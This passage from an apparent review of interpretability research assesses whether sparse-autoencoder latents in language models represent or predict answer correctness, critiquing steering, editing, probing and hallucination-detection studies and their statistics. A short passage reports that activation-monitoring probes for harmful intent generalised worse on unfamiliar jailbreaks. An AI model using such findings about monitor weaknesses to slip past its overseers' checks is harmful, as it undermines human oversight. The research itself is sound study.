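The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed value, the gradient's predictions were badly off for most latents. A test can also miss an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a latent in a toy model that seemed to have exactly zero effect because steering had pushed the output into a range that a ReLU sets to zero.

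Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish latents that match patterns in the input from latents that predictably change the output. In Gemma 2, steering worked much better with output latents than with input latents, which worked poorly even when their descriptions fitted the goal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best ones for steering.

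Even when a latent matters to the output, its effect may vary from text to text. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent on up to 64 texts and compared the resulting changes across the whole vocabulary. Of the 239 latents they had linked to the prompt-following tasks, only three changed the output in a consistent direction. A latent with a stable role can fail this test. For example, one that helps the model copy a word makes "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Among latents linked to the countries of cities that had enough data, the share with one consistent direction was 1.2% for TopK and lower for the two other designs. These results come from one layer of one model, and the criteria for consistency were strict.

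The latents that detect wrong answers may not be the ones that affect whether the model answers correctly. A latent might be active on most wrong answers but have no effect on later layers. Another might improve answers when a researcher steers with it, perhaps by making the model write out more steps, even though it is equally active on right and wrong answers.

### Editing one fact and leaving the others alone

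RAVEL is a more demanding causal test because it penalises side effects. It takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latents' values on "Paris" with their values on another city, such as "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still names French as the language people speak there. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

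Before the test, a training procedure uses labelled examples to select which latents to swap. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 latents for the country attribute alone. A good score therefore shows that swapping a group of latents can change the attribute, but not that any one of them represents "country". The score can also mislead because it averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact with how well it leaves the other facts alone. An edit that changes nothing gets zero on the first measure and full marks on the second, so it scores about 0.5.

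Makelov and colleagues compare autoencoders with a dictionary they built using labels. In their task, GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The dictionary's direction for "Mary receives the book" is the average activation on sentences where she does, minus the average over all sentences. They test whether the model can still do the task when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations, and whether it fails when only the reconstruction error is kept. They also use the latents to swap one name for another. With some autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, these edits worked about as well as edits made with the labelled dictionary.

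This comparison can show that an autoencoder performs worse than the activations allow, which its score alone can't. But it works only because earlier research had identified which facts about the sentence are used by GPT-2. To apply the comparison to reasoning, researchers would first need to know what the model computes at each step.

### Do trained latents beat random ones?

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless set of latents would get. Besides their synthetic tests, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three kinds that can't fully learn:

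- *Frozen decoder:* the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns.
- *Frozen encoder:* the encoder directions are random and never change. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder still learns.

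Korznikov and colleagues trained all the autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The autoencoders had about 74,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. The headline score for written descriptions was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained autoencoders. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL. They conclude that these tests aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

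The detailed results are less even. The table gives BatchTopK scores for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, followed by layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
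| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.73 / 0.52 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder throughout. In Gemma, the headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at causal editing, and the headline editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Across all settings, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three training runs of each kind. The editing scores for Llama and the other Gemma layer are all close to 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, so the near-ties there may mean only that the edits didn't work for any of the autoencoders.

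"Random" also needs care. Let $r$ be a soft-frozen latent's starting direction and $t$ any target direction at right angles to it. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

A soft-frozen latent of length one can keep the required similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with the target. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given target. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 1 with a given feature, but it can still learn a direction much closer to that feature than a random one would be.

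Reading texts, scoring descriptions and sparse probing all depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have a fully trainable encoder, so their good scores on these tests don't show that random latents pass them. The relevant baseline is the one with a frozen encoder, and it does worse; only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Even these latents carry some meaning, because they respond to activations from a trained language model, which already gives similar texts similar activations.

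When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which capped similarity with a perpendicular target at 0.31, the Gemma probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Latents can therefore score well on these tests even when their decoder directions are far from any true feature. A high score means little without a suitable baseline's score on the same test. For example, if the best latent in a trained autoencoder predicts right answers with an AUROC of 0.7 on fresh data, and the best latent in one with a frozen encoder does just as well, training the encoder has not improved the result.

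## Does any single latent represent correctness?

Several searches for a correctness latent borrow their method from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). That paper had a slightly different main goal, which was to find latents that distinguish the people, films, songs and cities a model knows about from those it doesn't.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. Then they recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name and gave every latent a *separation score*:

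$$s = (\text{share of known entities on which it is active}) - (\text{share of unknown entities on which it is active})$$

A latent that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for an unknown-entity latent. To find general latents, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

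A known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-entity latent is active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity latent in the 2B model was active 53% of the time and the known-entity latent 6%.

Both latents also affected how the chat version of the model behaved. When the researchers added the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along that direction, it declined much less often. Adding the known-entity latent's direction made the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss.

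### Knowing an entity is different from being right

A model can know who Michael Jordan is and still get his birthplace wrong. The known-entity latent can't show whether the model will get a particular fact right in sentences like the one about *12 Angry Men*, because the name comes before the fact. Attention only moves information forward, so the latent has the same value on the name whether the sentence goes on to the director or the running time, even if the model gets the first right and the second wrong. At most, the latent can predict how often the model is right about that film.

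Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the known-entity latent contributes to accuracy. They used entities with both a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs of questions, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name, and the latent's value tended to be higher too. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The activation at the name therefore carries information that improves accuracy, but this latent carries little or none of it.

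The effect on refusals also looks weaker at realistic strengths. Ferrando and colleagues' steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation. Che and Li confirmed that this makes the model decline many more questions, 79% instead of 33%. But when they set the unknown-entity latent on the name to a value near the top of its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Steering along the latent's direction can trigger refusals, but there is little evidence that the latent's ordinary values do.

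Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that separate right answers from wrong ones. They used a small Gemma chat model, excluded questions it declined to answer, and read the latents at the last token before the answer. They ranked latents by t-statistic instead of separation score, since uncertainty might change how active a latent is without switching it on or off. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions.

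On general text, however, this latent is most active on statements that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation or police haven't disclosed someone's condition. These statements can be true. The latent seems to represent missing information, which predicts errors because a model without the information it needs often guesses wrong. There is no particular reason to expect the latent to activate on an arithmetic mistake or a common misconception that the model has learned as fact.

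### A search for code correctness

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied both scores to programming. They tested the Gemma 2 2B base model on problems from MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python exercises. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and the line "# Solution:". The model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests.

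The researchers read the latents of Gemma Scope autoencoders at the last token of the prompt, in all 26 layers. They used half the problems to choose latents, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for testing. From more than 400,000 latents they picked four:

- The latents with the highest t-statistics, one for correct programs (5.1) and one for incorrect programs (5.7), served as predictors.
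- The latents with the highest separation scores, one for correct programs (0.22) and one for incorrect programs (0.20), served for steering.

The largest of 400,000 independent t-statistics would average about 4.7 by chance, so the results on the test problems are the ones that matter.

On those, both predictors had an AUROC of about 0.6, which is better than guessing but weak. The F1 score was 0.821 for detecting incorrect programs but only 0.504 for detecting correct ones. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no corresponding representation of correct code. They suggest using the latent that detects incorrect programs to flag code for developers to review.

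One problem with this interpretation is that the researchers read the latent before the model has written any code, so the latent can't be responding to anomalies in the program. It could only be responding to something about the coding problem or what the model is preparing to write.

### What always answering "wrong" would score

The larger problem is the base rate. The model passed 29.9% of the problems and failed 70.1%. A rule that calls every program wrong has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, so its score is

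$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} = 0.824$$

A rule that calls every program incorrect has a slightly higher F1 than the latent that predicts incorrect programs, which scores 0.821. A rule that calls every program correct has a precision of 0.299 and an F1 of 0.460, lower than the 0.504 of the latent that predicts correct programs. The difference between the two latents' published scores therefore comes mostly from how often the model fails, and only the "unreliable" latent beats the rule that gives every program the same label.

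The failure rate among the test problems could differ slightly from 70.1%. If it were below 69.6%, the error latent would come out just ahead. But the published percentages all fit a test set of 388 programs with 116 correct and 272 incorrect, which gives exactly 70.1%. With those counts, the published precision and recall determine what each latent did:

| Rule | Incorrect programs it identified, of 272 | Correct programs it identified, of 116 | Average of the two rates | F1 for its own class |
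|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error latent | 268 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.821 |
| Always "incorrect" | 272 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.824 |
| Correctness latent | 103 | 96 | 0.60 | 0.504 |
| Always "correct" | 0 | 116 | 0.50 | 0.460 |

The error latent flagged 381 of the 388 programs, so it would be useless as an alarm. Of the seven programs it did not flag, four were incorrect. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the correctness latent is more informative than the error latent, which is the reverse of the asymmetry they report.

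The error latent still contains some information, since its AUROC of about 0.6 shows a weak tendency to be higher before failures. But when a signal is weak and most programs fail, a threshold chosen for its F1 score tends to flag nearly every program, which discards the signal.

Tahimic and Cheng offer two further results as evidence that error detection is robust, but the base rate affects both. In the chat version of the model, which failed 61.6% of the problems, the error latent's F1 was 0.772, slightly above the 0.762 that always answering "incorrect" would score. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, and found that F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. Temperature can't change the latent's value, because the model computes it before sampling anything. It changes only the programs, and a higher temperature usually makes more of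 them fail. If 97.2% failed at the highest temperature, always answering "incorrect" would also score 0.986.

### Steering and removing the code latents

A latent that predicts correctness poorly could still affect whether programs work. When Tahimic and Cheng steered with the separation-score latent for correct programs, 11 of the incorrect programs (4.04%) became correct and 17 of the correct ones (14.66%) stopped working, so the pass rate fell from 29.9% to 28.4%.

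A correction rate of 4% is weak evidence that a direction is related to correctness. The researchers report that the 4.04% is statistically significant, but their unsteered baseline is zero by definition, because a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same program every time. Almost any disturbance will make a few borderline programs pass. In a separate experiment, removing the direction of an unrelated latent in layer 1 fixed 5.5% of the incorrect programs, more than steering towards "correct" did, though the two interventions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

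Steering also raised the test cases' share of the model's measured attention by 14.6 percentage points. But the same steering lowered the pass rate, so the experiment doesn't support Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that successful programming depends on attending to the tests.

They suggest limiting the damage by steering only when the error latent predicts a failure. This would make almost no difference, because that latent predicts failure for 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones.

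The steering latent for incorrect programs did worse. It needed a strength of 287 instead of 29, and the model then filled its output with the digit 8. The tokens this latent most promotes are mostly forms of "eight". Such output fails the tests, but it doesn't show how the model normally makes mistakes.

Tahimic and Cheng edited the model's weights so that it couldn't write along the correct-program direction. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% for the unrelated layer-1 latent. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. But the edited model often produced only comments or nothing at all, and the tokens that the latent most promotes are spaces, tabs and comment marks, so the edit may have removed the model's ability to lay out code. The test can't distinguish a direction that represents correctness from any other direction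 the model needs for writing Python.

A more specific test would count how many of the failed outputs are still complete programs that run. If removing the latent mainly produced programs that ran but gave wrong results, that would suggest the latent represents correctness. Comments and empty output suggest instead that removing it stops the model from writing code. A fairer comparison would also use several control latents from layer 16, the tested latent's layer, that are active on code about as often as the tested latent.

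### Whether a question has an answer

A general latent for an abstract property should work on very different kinds of text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information available. For example, a question about the date of birth of the beer pump's inventor is answerable if the accompanying passage gives that date. Answerability differs from correctness because a model can get an answerable question wrong, but both depend more on meaning than on particular words.

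They used a chat version of Gemma 2 and autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. They took 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, half of them answerable and half not, and looked for the single latents that best predicted answerability. The best ones reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on new SQuAD questions. Linear probes on the full activations reached about 0.9. They then applied the same latents and probes to four other datasets:

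- *Short passages with questions (IDK):* a few of the best latents matched the linear probe.
- *Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ):* the latents did badly.
- *Equations with or without an unknown variable:* several latents and the probe did well in layer 31, but much worse in layer 20.
- *Questions about celebrities or invented people:* a few latents did well in layer 31, where the linear probe did badly.

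The researchers also searched each dataset separately and found a latent with an accuracy above 0.8 in every case. For three of the datasets, the good latents in layer 20 weren't the ones that the SQuAD search had found. The autoencoder may have several narrower latents for different kinds of missing information, as splitting or absorption would produce. Each search may instead have found a latent that responds to a clue specific to its dataset, such as whether a symbol appears earlier in the equations. A general latent might also exist but rank too low on SQuAD to be selected.

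The main results use each latent's value before the threshold that sets small values to zero. Heindrich and colleagues chose this value because it reveals more predictive latents, but it also lets a latent predict answerability on questions where the latent is inactive. The results are therefore a generous estimate of what an active latent represents. The linear probes' performance also varied greatly on unfamiliar datasets, so uneven transfer isn't unique to autoencoders.

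### Other searches for error latents

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used 784 factual questions to look for a refusal latent and an error latent in Qwen3-1.7B. One latent, which promotes refusal openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", was active on every refusal. Adding its direction changed the most likely first token to such an opening for all 30 wrong answers tested, but only about a third of the full responses became refusals. Kazei found no comparable latent for wrong answers among all 32,768 latents. Those most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer.

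The autoencoder came from *Qwen-Scope*, had been trained on the base version of the model, and explained only half of the variance on these questions, so it could easily have missed information about correctness. The activations may also have contained little such information beyond what the question itself provided. A linear probe on the full activations predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than the best classifier that used only features of the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was more than 20 points on two public datasets, which makes that model much more promising for a latent search, but Kazei searched only the Qwen model's latents.

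*HalluSAE* (2026) does report single latents that match particular kinds of error, such as substituting a wrong number or a wrong name. But it selects only latents whose strongest activations all come from false answers, so it isn't surprising that the top examples for those latents are all errors.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) adapted that method to Gemma 3 and multiple-choice questions. They ranked latents separately by how much they depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and features of the text such as its length. A latent failed if it was in the top fifth of any ranking. Of the latents that the adapted method relied on, 95.5% failed consistently. The test is strict, since about 59% of latents would fail if the four rankings were independent, but the observed rate is still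 much higher.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then selected 55 latents that passed the checks and edited them one at a time. When they edited the question or the answer options, 0.189% of the edits to initially wrong cases made the answer right, compared with 0.058% for random active latents. The difference is probably real, but of 41,280 edits, 35 made a wrong answer right and 36 made a right answer wrong. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) also found in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* that removing single latents had negligible effects on multiple-choice performance.

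These failures to correct answers are limited evidence against a correctness latent, because a latent could represent the model's assessment of an answer without being able to improve the answer. As Kazei points out, the model can always refuse, but it needs a specific fact to answer correctly. If it doesn't know who won an award in 1968, no "correct" direction can supply the name.

### What would count as a correctness latent?

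A correctness latent should distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Ferrando and colleagues, Tahimic and Cheng, and Kazei read their latents before the model had answered, so those latents can't do this. A latent's value at the end of the prompt would be the same whether a working or a broken program followed. That value can predict whether the model is likely to succeed, but it can't represent whether a given answer is right.

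To test for correctness itself, researchers could sample many answers to each question, keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and measure the latent's activation at the end of each answer. Comparing answers only within a question holds the topic, difficulty and format constant, so a latent that tracks only those would have an AUROC of 0.5. Right and wrong answers could still differ in length and style, but small edits would control for that, such as changing one plus sign to a minus in a working program.

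The same latent would then have to work on new examples of other kinds, such as arithmetic and factual questions, and for different types of error. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because a model that has learned a misconception may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. The fair comparison is therefore with a probe trained on the full activation using correctness labels, along with a baseline that always gives the same answer and a classifier that uses only the text.

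Even if a latent predicted correctness well, that wouldn't show that the model uses it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented places from real ones but pushes the model's output away from refusing. Che and Li propose copying a latent's natural value between matched inputs and measuring how much of the difference in behaviour this reproduces. In a small model, they copied the values of 147 latents for whether a subject is singular or plural. Together, these reproduced about 95% of the difference in which verb form the model preferred, so a group of latents can pass this test.

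A test for correctness should measure what the model does after it has answered. Researchers could copy the latent's value from the end of a right answer to the end of a wrong one, and check whether the model becomes less likely to express doubt or fix the mistake. Copying the value from a wrong answer to a right one should make the model more likely to question the right answer. In both cases the model should still write fluent text and working code on unrelated tasks, a check missing from the 83.6% result.

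## Can correctness be predicted from many latents together?

Even if no single latent represents correctness, many latents could each contain a trace of it. To test for this, researchers train a probe on the whole code or a large part of it. A linear probe gives each latent a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \cdots + w_n z_n + b$$

The autoencoder supplies the latent values $z_j$, but the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to correctness labels. If the probe works on new answers, the latents contain information about correctness. But as in the earlier example of legal English, the probe may predict correctness by combining latents that represent other things.

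Many latents that each predict correctness weakly can predict it well together. Suppose each of 100 latents predicts right answers with an AUROC of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. If their values follow bell curves with the same spread and vary independently among right answers and among wrong answers, a probe that sums them has an AUROC of about 0.90, even though someone who inspected the latents one at a time would find none that looked like correctness.

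### Information and accessibility

The encoder computes the code from the activation, so the code can't contain any information about correctness that the activation lacks. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. If $y$ is the correctness label and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, then

$$I(z; y) \le I(x; y)$$

But a code can make information easier to extract. Suppose one coordinate $x$ of the activation is 0 for every right answer, and −2 or 2, equally often, for wrong answers. A linear probe on this coordinate does no better than chance, because any weight that raises the score at 2 lowers it at −2. Two latents with the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$ are both 0 for right answers, and exactly one of them is 1 for each wrong answer, so their sum separates the groups perfectly. The latents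 add no information, but the encoder's ReLU has done a computation that a linear probe can't do. A probe with its own ReLU layer could have learned the same computation from the labels.

Latents might also help when there are few labels. An activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and 50 labelled answers are far too few to determine a weight for each. If a handful of latents contained most of the information about correctness, a researcher could pick them out and fit weights only for those. To test whether latents help in either way, researchers have to compare them with the raw activation, using the same labelled examples.

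### An autoencoder for whole reasoning steps

Ordinary sparse autoencoders encode one token at a time, but a reasoning step can take dozens of tokens. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an autoencoder that encodes a whole step at once. Unlike the autoencoders described so far, it reconstructs the step's text rather than an activation.

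1. The encoder is a transformer that starts as a copy of a small language model, either Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. It reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and its final hidden state is a vector $h$.
2. One more layer turns $h$ into a sparse code, $\hat{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$, with as many latents as $h$ has numbers.
3. The decoder is a second transformer that starts from the same model. It reads the question, the earlier steps and the code, and predicts the current step one token at a time.

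For a step with $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and a context $C$ (the question and earlier steps), the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P\big(t_i \mid C, \hat{h}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big) + \lambda \|\hat{h}\|_1$$

The first term is small when the decoder gives each token of the step a high probability. Because the decoder also receives the context, the code only needs to contain what the step adds. For example, it doesn't need to store a number that the step copies from an earlier step. During training, $\lambda$ adjusts automatically to keep the sum of the latents' values near 10. This doesn't limit the number of active latents, which is roughly 260 per step in the Qwen version (about 29% of the total) and 320 in the Llama version (about 16%), so the code is much less sparse than usual.

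This loss has no term for correctness either. Yang and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict correctness from the codes, using labelled data. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder ones. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the dense state $h$ and on the latents of ordinary token-level autoencoders.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
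|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Token-level latents, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| Token-level latents, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Dense state $h$, Qwen / Llama | 72.3% / 73.4% | 74.5% / 79.1% |
| Step-level code, Qwen / Llama | 78.6% / 80.6% | 82.7% / 86.2% |

Step-level codes predicted correctness best on GSM8K, where they made about 27% to 34% fewer errors than the majority baseline, but token-level latents did best on MATH-500, even when the probe used only the last token. The paper's general conclusion that token-level latents can't predict most properties of a step therefore doesn't hold for correctness on these harder problems.

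The code makes some information more accessible to the probe than the dense state $h$ does. The code is a function of $h$, so $h$ contains everything the code does, yet the probe was 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate on the code. The difference is even larger for the length of a step. On GSM8K, the probe's typical error was about 2 tokens from the Qwen code and 23 tokens from $h$, compared with 28 for always guessing the average length. The length was clearly present in $h$, but the probe failed to extract it, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

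### Does the model know before it writes the step?

Yang and colleagues infer from these results that language models have at least partial awareness of a step's correctness "prior to generating the actual output". Their experiment doesn't test this, because the encoder reads the finished step. Someone who reads "12 × 4 = 46" can spot the mistake without having known about it in advance, and the probe may likewise be detecting errors already in the text. The code also predicts the step's first token very well, but the decoder needs that token to rebuild the text, so this isn't evidence of planning.

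The encoder also differs from the original language model because it was trained further, on about 385,000 worked solutions for the GSM8K experiments and 860,000 for MATH-500. Its hidden state may therefore contain information about correctness that the original model never computed.

Another problem is that the researchers decoded each code back into text and labelled the decoded step. If the decoder got a number wrong, a correct step could be labelled "incorrect", so the probe may partly have learned which codes the decoder handles badly. A program checked the numbers for GSM8K, but GPT-4o-mini judged the steps for MATH-500, so the MATH-500 accuracies measure agreement with another language model, including its mistakes.

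The paper also describes its probes as linear, but they are three-layer networks, which can do some of the checking themselves. A successful linear probe would have been better evidence that the code already contained a usable signal of correctness.

A more direct test would leave the language model unchanged and record its activation just before the step begins. Researchers could then sample many versions of the step, grade them, and check whether a probe on that activation predicts the fraction that are correct.

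The probe may still be useful even if it only detects mistakes after the fact. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote by the probe's estimate of how likely it was to be correct. For the two small models, this beat an ordinary majority vote by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of fairly easy problems. Majority voting alone improved on the average single solution by about 5 to 24 points.

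They also used the Qwen-based probe to weight the votes of two larger models on three harder sets of problems. Accuracy didn't change in four of the six combinations. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 80.2% to 80.8% on MATH-500, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 86.7% to 90.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is one more problem out of 30. The comparison doesn't include simpler weights, such as the probability the model assigned to its own solution, so even the gains for small models may be possible without a sparse code.

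### Latents compared with raw activations

The broadest comparison so far found no overall advantage for latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts. Some questions are about whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Others are about whether an answer is right, such as "asexual" for the type of reproduction that binary fission exemplifies.

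The researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. For sparse probing, they trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 16 or 128 latents. For the raw activations, they tried logistic regression and four other methods, including a small neural network.

They then imagined a researcher who tries every method on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If latents are useful, adding latent probes to the options should raise the researcher's average score on separate test data. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would choose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score would fall slightly.

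Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, so they tested four:

- *Few labels:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Unbalanced classes:* between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- *Wrong labels:* up to half of the training labels flipped.
- *Changed text:* test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language.

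Latents gave no improvement on average in the first three conditions, and often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the text changed. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Removing latents that another language model labeled irrelevant helped a little on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the text.

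These results are averages over many kinds of property, so latents could still have an advantage for correctness. But they are strong evidence against expecting one by default, especially since sparse latents didn't show the expected advantage with few labels, where they should have helped most.

The same study found one case where a latent had an advantage because the autoencoder was trained without labels. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, three language models together disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On these disputed sentences, one latent that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the language models more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and much more often than logistic regression on raw activations, since both of those methods had learned partly from labels that were probably wrong. But all three methods were about equally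 accurate over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences with good labels.

Latents can also help researchers notice that a probe relies on a spurious cue. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. The researchers could also find this by running the ordinary probe over general text and looking at where it scored highest, but that took more work.

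Google DeepMind's results from 2025 point in the same direction. In the harmful-intent experiments described earlier, Smith and colleagues found that probes on the reconstruction did worse than probes on the activation when the jailbreaks were unfamiliar. This result also bears on latents, because a linear probe on the reconstruction is a linear probe on the latents with restricted weights:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = \sum_j (w \cdot d_j)\, z_j + w \cdot b_{\text{pre}}$$

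A probe trained directly on the latents can give them any weights, so it might do better. But *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports that both the DeepMind work and Kantamneni and colleagues' study found that methods using latents rarely beat the best alternative and generalised worse.

A probe on the last token can miss latents that were active earlier. *Max-pooling* addresses this by taking each latent's highest value over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 datasets, latents beat raw activations on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. They then let the probe on raw activations use all the tokens too, by learning how much weight to give each one. The latents' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent gain had come from using more tokens.

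### Predicting factual errors

Some more favourable results come from detecting *hallucinations*, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, studied GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for it. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. From these they took 10,000 answers, half of them right, and split them into training and test sets with no question in both.

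They used an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents, max-pooled the latents over the tokens, and kept the 1,000 that differed most between right and wrong answers. With enough labels, a probe on these latents beat one on the raw activation at the last token. They also tested a *prompted probe*, which adds a question about the answer's correctness to the end of the text and then reads the raw activation at the last token. It did about as well as the latent probe with enough labels and better with few, but it takes extra computation each time. All three probes detected errors much better than GPT-4o's own yes-or-no verdicts.

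This is good evidence that the latents contain information related to factual errors. But every answer to a given question has the same label, so a probe could do well by recognising hard questions without assessing the answers. For example, it could learn that the language model usually answers questions about minor award winners incorrectly. The within-question comparison proposed earlier would control for this.

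The main comparison also lets the latent probes use every token but limits the raw-activation probes to the last one. Max-pooling the raw activations didn't help, but that is a poor comparison because their individual coordinates have no special meaning. An attention-weighted probe would be fairer. Tillman and Mossing tested transfer to new kinds of text only for violence and harassment. In those tests, the latent probes sometimes generalised worse than raw last-token probes that scored similarly on familiar text.

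*HalluSAE* also reports better results than probes on raw activations. It chooses 100 latents from layers 23 to 35 of Gemma-2-9B according to how much they favour the wrong answer's token over the right answer's, and trains a linear probe on them. The probe's AUROC was 0.93 on questions like those it was trained on and 0.80 on TriviaQA, a different set of questions. HaloScope, the best competing method, scored 0.84 and 0.79.

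The advantage on new questions is only 0.015, and the methods differ in more than their use of latents. HaloScope's classifier was a small neural network that read six layers between 30 and 40. Without a linear probe on raw activations from layers 23 to 35, it isn't clear whether the latents or the layers produced the advantage. The paper also gives the TriviaQA score as 0.804 in one place and 0.840 in another, a larger difference than the method's lead over HaloScope.

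### Detecting unsupported claims

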